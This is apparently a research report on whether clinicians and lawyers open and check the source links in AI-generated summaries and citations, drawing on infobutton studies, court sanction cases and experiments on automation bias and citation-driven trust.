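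Hospital totals can hide this. *Answering Clinicians Questions within EHR with Infobuttons* (2015), a set of presentation slides, lists about 100,000 infobutton sessions a month at Partners HealthCare and 20,000 at Intermountain. The slides don't give the number of clinicians or icons, so, as with Epic's count of summary uses, we can't calculate a rate of use from these figures.

An early trial at Vanderbilt University Hospital does have a denominator close to the number of links. In *Effect of CPOE user interface design on user-initiated access*, Rosenbloom, Geissbuhler and colleagues (2005) studied clinicians using the hospital's computerised ordering system on seven internal medicine wards between April 1999 and March 2000. For one group, the system displayed a highlighted link whenever it had relevant educational material or patient information. The other group could reach the same kind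 of material through the standard system, without highlighted links. The last row of the table is calculated from the trial's totals.

| | Highlighted links | Standard system |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician-days | 4,466 | 3,397 |
| Opportunities to open material | 240,504 | 178,235 |
| Times clinicians opened it | 278 | 18 |
| Days with at least one opening | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Openings per opportunity | 0.12% | 0.01% |

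With highlighting, clinicians opened material at about 11 times the rate per opportunity that they did without it. But each of them still did so only about once every 16 days, despite having more than 50 opportunities a day. Rosenbloom and colleagues described the absolute rates as low. A chart-summary vendor could improve its links by as much and still have nearly all of them go unopened.

Use was low even though clinicians have many questions. Del Fiol, Curtis and colleagues (2013) report in *Disseminating Context-Specific Access to Online Knowledge Resources within Electronic Health Record Systems* that clinicians have between 0.2 and 1.5 questions for each patient they see, and that more than half go unanswered. Even at the lowest rate, a doctor who sees 200 patients a month would have 40 questions, while the highest average in the infobutton review was 7.4 uses. She might ask a colleague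 or search elsewhere for some of the rest, but Del Fiol and colleagues name time and effort among the main barriers to using reference material.

Faster links may help only a little. *Topic-specific Infobuttons Reduce Search Time but their Clinical Impact is Unclear* is a critical summary of a 2007 trial in which some infobuttons took clinicians straight to a topic, such as dosage. These clinicians spent 35.5 seconds on each search, compared with 43 seconds for the others. They also used infobuttons 20.5% more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial left out people who seldom used infobuttons, so it can't show whether clinicians who ignore links would start using them if they were faster.

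Infobuttons are the nearest older parallel to source links, but they provide general medical information, such as the usual dose of a drug, which a doctor may already know. A source link can show her the dose a particular patient takes, which she couldn't have learned from training. Clinicians could therefore have good reason to ignore most infobuttons and still need to open source links.

### What carries over to chart summaries

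Clinicians probably open source links more often than web readers do, mainly because they have more responsibility. A doctor who acts on a wrong dose can harm a patient and may be liable for it, while someone who reads a wrong answer about a film star loses little. Many web searches and page views also involve nothing worth checking, which lowers the average rates, whereas a clinician usually opens a chart because she has to do something for the patient.

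Source links in a chart can also be easier to use than those on Google or Wikipedia, which take the reader to another website where the article may be long, have changed since the summary was written, or require payment. A clinician already has access to the patient's notes, and some tools open the cited passage beside the summary. The source may also contain something she needs for her next task, such as the exact measurement from a scan.

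Other differences should make a clinician click less than a web reader. She may be short of time, know the patient already or be tired of opening sources that only confirm the summary. Web readers also click out of curiosity, as the popularity of Wikipedia's obituaries suggests, and a busy clinician has less time for that. If the hospital has tested and approved the tool, she might assume that someone else has already done the checking.

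A web reader who wants to see the source behind a sentence will usually click the citation, but a doctor can also find the note through the chart's menu. This lowers the click rate but doesn't necessarily mean that doctors check less. Low use of the links would be more worrying in a tool whose users rarely opened the notes any other way.

These effects can't be combined into a rate for clinicians. Responsibility probably raises the rate most, especially before a dangerous decision. But the Vanderbilt clinicians were also responsible for real patients, and they opened the highlighted material at about one in 870 opportunities. Most of that material probably mattered less to them than the source of a doubtful statement would, so their rate isn't an upper limit on how often clinicians would open source links. It does suggest that a hospital shouldn't assume its staff will open links just because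 they are professionals.

Hospitals also need to know why clinicians click, since the Wikipedia data suggest that many clicks have little to do with checking. They could ask clinicians, after a sample of clicks, whether they were confirming a statement or looking for more detail. The infobutton trial did something similar, showing a short questionnaire after a random 30% of sessions. Only 25 people responded, giving 115 answers out of a possible 1,161, so hospitals would probably also need to watch or interview some clinicians.

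## Do lawyers check the sources that legal AI tools cite?

Court records show that some lawyers don't check, but there seems to be no published figure for how often lawyers open the sources that an AI tool cites. Law is a useful comparison because lawyers have unusually strong reasons to look. They sign the documents they file, and a judge can fine them for a false citation in a public order, whereas web readers, who rarely click citations, seldom suffer for ignoring one.

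According to Williams's *From Process to Evidence* (2026), New York judges can adopt a model rule, in effect since June 2026, that requires anyone using AI for a court filing to "carefully review" the filing and make sure it contains no invented cases. The person's signature certifies that they did this. The American Bar Association gives lawyers more discretion. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers may check less if earlier testing gives them good reason to rely on the results.

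A lawyer can type a citation into a legal database and find out within moments whether the case exists. Reading the case to see whether it supports her argument takes longer.

### Failures that reach a court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions worldwide. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by that date.

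Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. As an exception, he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry doesn't necessarily mean the court punished anyone, because some courts only gave a warning.

A smaller British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), has a similar mix. The barrister Matthew Lee provisionally classes 64% of his 100 entries as people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% as lawyers or law firms. He warns that these percentages don't show which group makes more mistakes.

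Neither collection can give a rate of checking, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The number of entries depends on four things:

entries = *N* × *f* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

Here *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *f* the share whose drafts contain a false citation, *c* the share of those drafts that the lawyer corrects, and *d* the share of the uncorrected filings that a court notices and writes about. If *f* is 4% and *d* is 50%, there would be 360 entries whether lawyers prepared 90,000 filings with AI and corrected 80% of the bad drafts, or prepared 18,000 and corrected none.

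The trend is equally hard to interpret. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may have started checking more, chatbots may have invented fewer precedents, or judges may have stopped writing about every case. Fortune (2025) published the claim that the vast majority of lawyers who use AI verify its citations. That could well be true, but a count of failures can't show whether it is.

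### What the lawyers did and didn't check

In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a federal case in New York, a lawyer filed two briefs that cited several nonexistent cases. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the judge's order. The lawyer never explained where the cases came from. She told the court that she manually checks case names, docket numbers and citations against legal databases, and verifies that each source supports her point. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein concluded that she had not done so for these briefs, because checking any of the invented citations manually would have instantly shown that it was fake. He ordered her to pay $2,500.

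Her statement resembles what people say in surveys about how much they check. The judge could test it only because the briefs contained errors that a genuine check would have caught. If every citation had been correct, the briefs would not have shown whether she had opened the sources.

The closest parallel to the problem with chart summaries is a murder appeal in New Mexico. A defence lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials, expecting it to produce "a bulletproof summary". He then filed a brief containing testimony from witnesses who didn't exist, although checking it against the transcript he already had would have revealed the mistakes. In September 2026, the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt for failing to verify the brief, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Lawyer fined $5,000 after filing ChatGPT-made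 fake testimony in murder case* (2026).

Some lawyers don't open the sources even after learning of an error. In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented the original ruling. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, the lawyers went back to ChatGPT when the court questioned their citations in 2023, and submitted copies of the supposed rulings that it had also invented. A clinician could make the same mistake by asking a summary tool whether its summary is correct.

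*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found in several court documents that lawyers who fail to check citations often blame a lack of time. Experienced lawyers can also fail to check. According to the National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*, a South Carolina lawyer with forty years in practice hurriedly wrote a motion over a weekend and included cases suggested by Microsoft Copilot without checking that they existed.

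The threat of punishment doesn't always work either. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer kept filing false citations after the court had challenged him about earlier ones. In February 2026, the judge ended the case by entering judgment against his client.

These cases are better evidence of whether lawyers check AI output at all than of whether they open links. Court records usually don't identify the AI tool. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and about half of those were ChatGPT or another GPT model. A lawyer who copies a case name from a chatbot may have no link to click. But a product sold to lawyers was named in roughly 30 to 40 entries, so buying a specialist product evidently doesn't guarantee that the user will check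 its sources. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company behind Westlaw.

### A real case can be the wrong source

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) is the best-known test of legal research products. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to several tools and reviewed the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. The legal products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Vendors have changed their products since the test, so these figures may not match current error rates.

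Magesh and colleagues' definition of a hallucination is less dated than their numbers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. Suppose a tool says that a tenant has 30 days to appeal an eviction, and links to a real case. If the limit is 14 days, the answer is wrong. If the limit is 30 days but the case concerns repairs and never mentions appeals, the answer is right but the source doesn't support it.

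A lawyer who only confirms that the case exists would miss both problems. She would have to read enough of the case to see that it doesn't address appeals. Even then, she might not discover that the answer is wrong, because a case can support an answer that a later law has made incorrect.

Links in chart summaries usually lead to real notes, so a clinician learns very little from the quick legal check of confirming that the source exists. She needs the slower check of reading the note to see whether it supports the summary.

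Courts are also seeing errors that a quick check won't catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law. A lawyer who finds the case in a database may feel reassured and never look for the quotation.

Newer accuracy figures are mostly for general chatbots. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT, released between late 2023 and late 2025, the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. They didn't count real cases that failed to support the argument, so the full error rate must have been higher.

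Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They inserted errors into extracts from real briefs and asked GPT-5 to find them using search tools. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Its overall F1 score, which combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its warnings that were right, was 55.0%. If both overall figures come from the same pooled results, only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A lawyer using it would still have to open many sources herself.

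### Has anyone measured the checking itself?

Williams proposes judging whether lawyers rely on a tool sensibly by how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. He writes that no such body of evidence exists for legal AI. Studies have counted how often particular tools fail, but haven't measured how likely lawyers are to notice. No published product logs seem to show how often lawyers open a cited source, although companies that sell research tools could presumably record this.

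Surveys mostly ask about attitudes. The legal AI company Supio reports in *Why won't attorneys use AI output they can't verify?* (2026) that 99% of attorneys say they won't use AI content they cannot verify. A lawyer could honestly say this and still not open any links, because she may want the option of checking or feel reassured that a link is there. Supio also has a commercial interest in lawyers wanting traceable answers.

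Other surveys show how widely lawyers use AI. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) describes one with more than 700 respondents. Widespread use makes the lack of data on checking more important, but doesn't help estimate how often lawyers check sources.

Randomised trials have measured the quality and speed of legal work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz assigned law students realistic tasks to complete with or without GPT-4, then graded the work blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

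Schwarcz and colleagues followed this with *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), which included Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal material before it answers. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each completed six tasks: two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Best of AI, a news aggregator, gives productivity gains of 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent AI, depending on the task.

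The students' better work doesn't show that they opened the sources, because they could have corrected bad drafts or received good ones, as in the Duke trial of Scout. The speed gains are also hard to apply to legal practice, since a student in an experiment doesn't risk a public fine or a client's case.

Members of the public may check even less, though the evidence is thin. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses 153 Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems. A minority of users described checking the advice, for example by comparing answers from different chatbots. Most didn't mention checking, though they may have done it.

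### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that as AI makes lawyers more efficient, they must check its output by hand correspondingly more, so its net value to them will often be negligible. He reasons that AI tools cannot determine whether a statement is true and often don't show how they reached it, while lawyers have a strict duty not to mislead the court. He calls the paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

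*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers spend checking. It argues that lawyers already verify work by junior colleagues and experts, and that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting with a blank page. But it also says many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, so some of the checking that AI is supposed to build on may never have happened.

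A commenter on the article points out that a lawyer can stop searching once they find a real case, but may search for some time before concluding that an invented one doesn't exist.

Lawyers can keep some of the time AI saves by checking selectively. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes the burden of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work, and Formal Opinion 512 also lets lawyers vary how much they check. As an invented example, suppose a memo with 20 citations takes four hours by hand and one hour with AI, before any checking. Looking up a case takes 30 seconds, and reading it properly takes nine minutes, including the lookup. Suppose also that 2% of the citations lead to a real case that doesn't support the memo, and that reading the case always reveals this.

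| What the lawyer does | Time spent checking | Time saved overall | Chance that an unsupported claim remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 20 cases | 180 minutes | None | 0% |
| Reads the 8 most important and looks up the other 12 | 78 minutes | 102 minutes | 22% |
| Looks up all 20 but reads none | 10 minutes | 170 minutes | 33% |

Full checking removes the whole saving in this example, as Yuvaraj predicts. Reading eight cases keeps more than half of it, but leaves about a one in five chance of an unsupported claim. Whether this is acceptable depends on how well the lawyer chooses the eight. Williams points out that the lawyer needs to know a tool's strengths and weaknesses to choose them, and that this evidence is missing.

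The same calculation gives a worse result for clinicians. At an assumed 20 seconds per claim, a clinician would need just over 12 minutes to check a Scout answer with 37 claims, the average in Duke's hand-checked sample. Participants in the Duke trial took less time than that, on average, to do the whole task without AI.

### Who else reads the document?

The people who read a court filing have reason to look for mistakes. The opposing lawyer can damage the other side's case by showing that a citation is false, and the judge and her clerks may look up the cases before ruling. Liu and colleagues note that when a lawyer doesn't check the citations, these readers have to, even though courts consider them badly placed to do it. Their checks are also why Charlotin has so many decisions to list.

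Unlike a court filing, a chart summary has no opponent reading it for errors. The next doctor may see a newly generated summary instead of the one her colleague read, and neither doctor has a reason to check the other's. If a patient reacts badly to a drug, the team will look for a medical cause and may never go back to the sentence that misled the prescriber. A hospital could therefore have as many unchecked errors as a court but far fewer reports of them.

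Lawyers also know that someone may catch their mistakes, which should make them check more than clinicians do. But a clinician may care more about preventing harm to her patient than a lawyer does about avoiding a fine. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that both professions still check AI output, clinicians because patients' safety is at stake and lawyers because courts punish mistakes. The paper bases this argument on incentives and does not measure what either group does. Its medical examples are mainly documents that a clinician helps to produce, such as discharge summaries, rather than background summaries that nobody has to approve.

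## Does opening the source catch the error?

A lawyer who reads a cited case can still fail to notice that it doesn't support her argument, and a clinician can misjudge a linked note in the same way. The chance that a source link exposes an error is therefore:

chance of opening the link on the wrong statement × chance of recognising the mismatch

Suppose, as an invented example, that clinicians open 1.5% of links at random and recognise 80% of the mismatches they see. They would catch 1.2% of errors (1.5% × 80%). If they chose links well enough to open 20% of those on wrong statements, they would catch 16% (20% × 80%).

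Clinicians open so few links that getting better at recognising mismatches would barely help. If they recognised every mismatch but still chose links at random, they would catch only 1.5% of errors. The formula doesn't count errors that a clinician spots from memory or elsewhere in the chart, and it doesn't apply to omissions, which have no link to open.

### Can a low opening rate be reasonable?

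Most statements in a good summary are correct, and opening the source of a correct statement does little for patient safety. A clinician who opens links mainly when something looks wrong could therefore catch a useful share of errors with very few clicks.

In the earlier hypothetical, clinicians opened 180 of the 12,000 links the tool displayed. Suppose 240 of the linked statements (2%) are wrong and each check takes 20 seconds.

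| | Links opened at random | Links chosen well |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements opened | about 4 of 240 (1.5%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| Correct statements opened | about 176 of 11,760 (1.5%) | 132 of 11,760 (1.1%) |
| Errors caught | about 3 | about 38 |
| Checking time per error caught | 21 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

Both groups of clinicians open 1.5% of links and spend an hour checking, but the second group catches 13 times as many errors, so a hospital couldn't tell from the opening rate alone which group it employed.

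The argument works better for an accurate tool than for a poor one. If one statement in 12 were wrong, there would be 1,000 errors, and 180 openings could reach at most 18% of them. The skilled group in the table still misses about 200 of the 240 errors, unless its members catch some another way.

To defend a low opening rate, a hospital would need to know how often its clinicians open the links on wrong statements. Reviewers could compare the record with all 180 statements whose links were opened and a random sample of 1,000 whose links were not. Suppose they found 48 errors in the first group and 16 in the second. At the sample's error rate, there would be about 190 errors among all the statements with unopened links, so clinicians would have opened roughly 20% of the links on wrong statements.

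The reviewers would also have to record how serious each error was. Clinicians who open 20% of the links on wrong statements may be checking mostly misdated clinic visits and leaving wrong doses of blood thinners unchecked. The heart-failure pilot gives some reason to doubt that clinicians check the statements that matter most, since physicians there usually accepted a patient's dry weight without consulting the record.

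### How many errors do clinicians miss in AI output?

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages by planting errors and counting how many got through. PcMED Project summarises the experiment in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages with draft replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians edited the drafts as if they were going to send them.

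On average, the 20 physicians each left about two thirds of the four faulty drafts uncorrected. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The experiment didn't compare drafts with and without source links, so it can't show whether links would have helped. It also measured corrections, so it may have left out problems that physicians noticed but thought too small to fix. The result does suggest that reading a draft and taking responsibility for it often isn't enough to catch an error.

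Clinicians may also fail to use evidence that is already on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

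| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists did not need to open a source, because the mammogram was already in front of them. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced usually chose a wrong category, though not always the suggested one. Categorising a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing two doses, so clinicians checking a chart summary would probably do better. But the radiologists' first ten suggestions were correct, and the first few source links a clinician opens will usually confirm the summary too.

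### NYU Langone's hospital course study

A hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and physician-written hospital courses for 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone in December 2023. The AI versions came from a tool built into Epic and had no links to the notes at that time.

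Ten residents spent 10 minutes reading each patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each version, aiming to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation, which here means errors as well as invented details. The researchers didn't tell the residents who wrote each version, although some may have recognised the AI's style.

Residents changed a smaller share of the text in the AI drafts (31.5%) than in the physicians' versions (44.8%), partly because the AI drafts were longer. They changed about 617 characters in the AI drafts and 782 in the physicians' versions, a difference that could have been due to chance.

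Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing who had written each one. Each pair was rated twice, giving 200 ratings. The attendings rated the AI versions as more complete but more prone to error. In 52 ratings (26%) they judged that the physician's version contained less confabulation, though only slightly less in 43 of those. In 19 (9.5%) they judged that the AI's version contained less, and in the other 129 they saw no difference.

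Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors. They list automation bias as one possible reason, along with the model's training, its instructions and the study design. But the attendings compared whole texts rather than counting errors, and nobody counted the errors before editing. So the residents may have missed a larger share of the errors in the AI drafts, or they may have been equally careful with drafts that started with more errors.

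The second explanation is quite plausible. The models couldn't read a whole admission at once, so the software summarised each note, combined those summaries by day, and wrote the hospital course from the results. Small and colleagues say this process often put events in the wrong order, and the attendings named sequence errors among the main problems. To catch such an error, a resident had to know when things had happened, and ten minutes is little time to learn that from an unfamiliar patient's record. In a commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) also suggest that the residents may have missed subtle errors because the review was short and they didn't know the patients.

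After the study, NYU Langone worked with Epic to add citations linking the facts in each draft to the clinical notes. Subramanian and Rosner consider this a key feature for busy clinicians, though they warn hospitals to plan for the limits of human vigilance. Newer models can also read much more text at once, which removes the need to summarise summaries. If the drafts now contain fewer errors, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the links.

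NYU Langone doesn't seem to have published any results showing whether the links helped. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small describes plans for a randomised trial that would give only some clinicians the tool, then compare clinicians' note quality and time spent. That would test the tool as a whole, but to test the links, the hospital would have to give some clinicians the same drafts with the links hidden.

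TechTarget reports that Stanford's MedAgentBrief system emailed physicians 1,274 draft discharge summaries over ten weeks, with citations meant to reduce hallucinations. The pilot covered 384 discharges, and physicians used the draft in 57% of them. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors. The drafts may have been accurate, physicians may have corrected them well, or the remaining mistakes may have gone unnoticed, so this isn't evidence that the citations helped physicians catch errors.

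A trial registered at another university hospital may help separate the first two explanations. According to Veeva's *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries*, it randomly assigns discharges to AI-assisted or ordinary writing and assesses the AI summaries before and after residents edit them. Comparing the two versions would show how much the residents improved the drafts.

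### What happens when physicians have to judge the citations?

The most detailed evidence on recognizing errors comes from dermatology. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system called CORA, which answers medical questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

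For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone. She then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and had to mark whether each passage supported the answer. Finally, she could keep her answer or change it. The invitations didn't mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. Of the 46 participants, 37 improved and only one got worse. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

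The results look less reassuring for decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed. The table separates these decisions by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Saw support | Saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

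Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer almost always kept their own answer. Those who thought a passage supported the wrong answer gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and that physicians didn't reliably notice the difference.

This study set the formula's chance of opening the source to 100%, since physicians had to rate every passage before continuing. The software also highlighted the sentences relevant to the question. Physicians still saw support for the wrong answer in 23 of the 48 cases where they had started with the right one. They kept the right answer in 31 of the 48, or 64.6%. Using that figure instead of 80% in the invented example would reduce the share of errors caught through selective checking from 16% to about 13%.

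A clinician reading a chart summary might do worse, because she usually hasn't worked out the answer beforehand. The physicians in these 48 cases had already committed to a correct answer, so they had a reason to question a different one. A clinician who reads that a patient's dry weight is 82 kg may have no figure of her own to compare it with.

However, comparing a claim with its source is often simpler when the source is a chart. A dermatology guideline describes patients in general, so the physician has to work out how the passage applies to the case in the question. A discharge note records one patient's weight on one day, and a reader can see at once that 78 kg and 82 kg don't match. The reader will still go wrong if the note is out of date or the key line is outside the highlighted passage, as in the apixaban example.

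The gap between 92.0% and 34.8% is large, but the groups contained only 25 and 23 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals, 79.2% to 100% and 17.2% to 52.6%, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the citations caused physicians to give up correct answers. Chanda and colleagues recorded which passages physicians found supportive, but didn't assign supportive or unsupportive passages at random. A physician who was unsure of her first answer might have been more likely both to find a passage supportive and to change her mind, whatever the passage contained. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the answer may have persuaded them first and then led them to find the passages supportive. Because every physician saw citations, the study can't show how many would have given up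 a correct answer without them.

Overall, the physicians' judgements were still a useful guide to whether CORA was right. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority saw support, and on 65.8% of those where a majority saw none. The danger was in the 7.1% of apparently supported answers that were wrong.

### Do citations raise trust when nobody opens them?

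A clinician might trust a statement more because it has a citation, even without opening the citation. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 303 members of the public recruited online. Participants asked ten questions of their choice, received short answers from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and holding the mouse over a number showed its web address. For some participants, the addresses came from a search related to the answer. For others, the software picked them at random from citations for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

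Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Because the researchers assigned citations at random, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the CORA comparison.

Participants checked few of these citations. They hovered over at least one in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. Hovering showed only the web address, so these figures overstate how often people checked. Participants rated more than 90% of the answers without looking even at the address, so most of the extra trust must have come from unopened citations.

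The extra trust seems to have disappeared when people looked at a bad citation. Participants who checked random citations rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In general, people who checked a citation rated the answer lower. Checking may not be what lowered their trust, since people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

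When Ding and colleagues compared zero, one and five citations, they treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant supplied about ten of them. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the result looks more certain than it is. The participants also weren't clinicians, and they chose their own questions, some of which they could probably have answered themselves.

A clinician has more reason than these participants to doubt an uncited statement about a patient's treatment, but she may also know that the software attaches a link to every sentence. If so, the presence of a link doesn't help her judge which sentences are reliable, and she could learn to ignore it. None of the studies described here measured the size of either effect among clinicians reading chart summaries.

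### A cheap aid or false reassurance?

The argument for links is that they help clinicians calibrate their trust, relying on correct statements and doubting wrong ones. A link takes up little space, takes no time unless the reader opens it, and can save her a long search when she doubts a statement. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations generally made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and helped them rely appropriately on right ones. Kambhamettu and colleagues found that their phrase-level links helped readers answer far more questions correctly when the summary contained an error.

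The opposing view is that links reassure people who never open them. Ding and colleagues' experiment supports this most directly. Chanda and colleagues go further, arguing that evidence displayed to encourage scrutiny can replace that scrutiny, even when a physician has read the evidence.

Both effects can occur in the same hospital because they mostly occur at different moments. Opening a link can help a clinician check one statement, but it can also reassure her about the 11 others whose links she doesn't open. Whether the links make the patient safer depends on what the clinician would have done without them.

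Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clinician using summaries without links catches 10% of errors by searching the chart or from memory. Links make the summaries look better documented, so she searches less and catches only 6% in those ways. If she opens links at random and catches another 1.2%, her total falls to 7.2%, and the links have made her less safe. If she chooses them well and catches another 16%, her total rises to 22%. (This assumes that she doesn't catch the same error twice.)

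Critics of links would have to demonstrate the drop from 10% to 6%. Ding and colleagues showed that citations raised people's stated trust, but not that people then did less checking of other kinds. People's behaviour may not follow their stated trust. The NASA scientists who used PaperTrail trusted the AI less but didn't edit its draft more. The evidence for links is also incomplete, because most of the experiments that favour them gave people a question to answer or a reason to look.

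The reassurance of seeing a source link probably does less harm where clinicians rarely search the chart anyway, because they have little checking to give up. It could do more harm among careful readers who used to open the cardiology note before prescribing and now feel that the link makes this unnecessary. A hospital might therefore benefit more from links in a rushed clinic, provided someone there opens them, than on a ward where staff already read the notes.

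Chanda and colleagues suggest several designs that might reduce false reassurance. The software could warn the reader when its search for evidence went poorly, or show whether a source establishes a statement or is only about the same subject. It could also require an explicit check before a physician changes her answer. In a chart summary, a hospital could require checks only for a few statements where an error would be dangerous, such as the dose of a blood thinner.

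They also propose an experiment that would separate the two effects. Physicians would see correct and incorrect AI answers. Some answers would have no citations, and the rest would be paired with evidence that supports the answer, contradicts it or only concerns the same topic. Researchers could adapt this to chart summaries by planting the same errors in summaries with and without links and letting clinicians read them as they normally would. They should count every error that clinicians catch, however they catch it, because counting only link openings would miss the checks that people stopped making.
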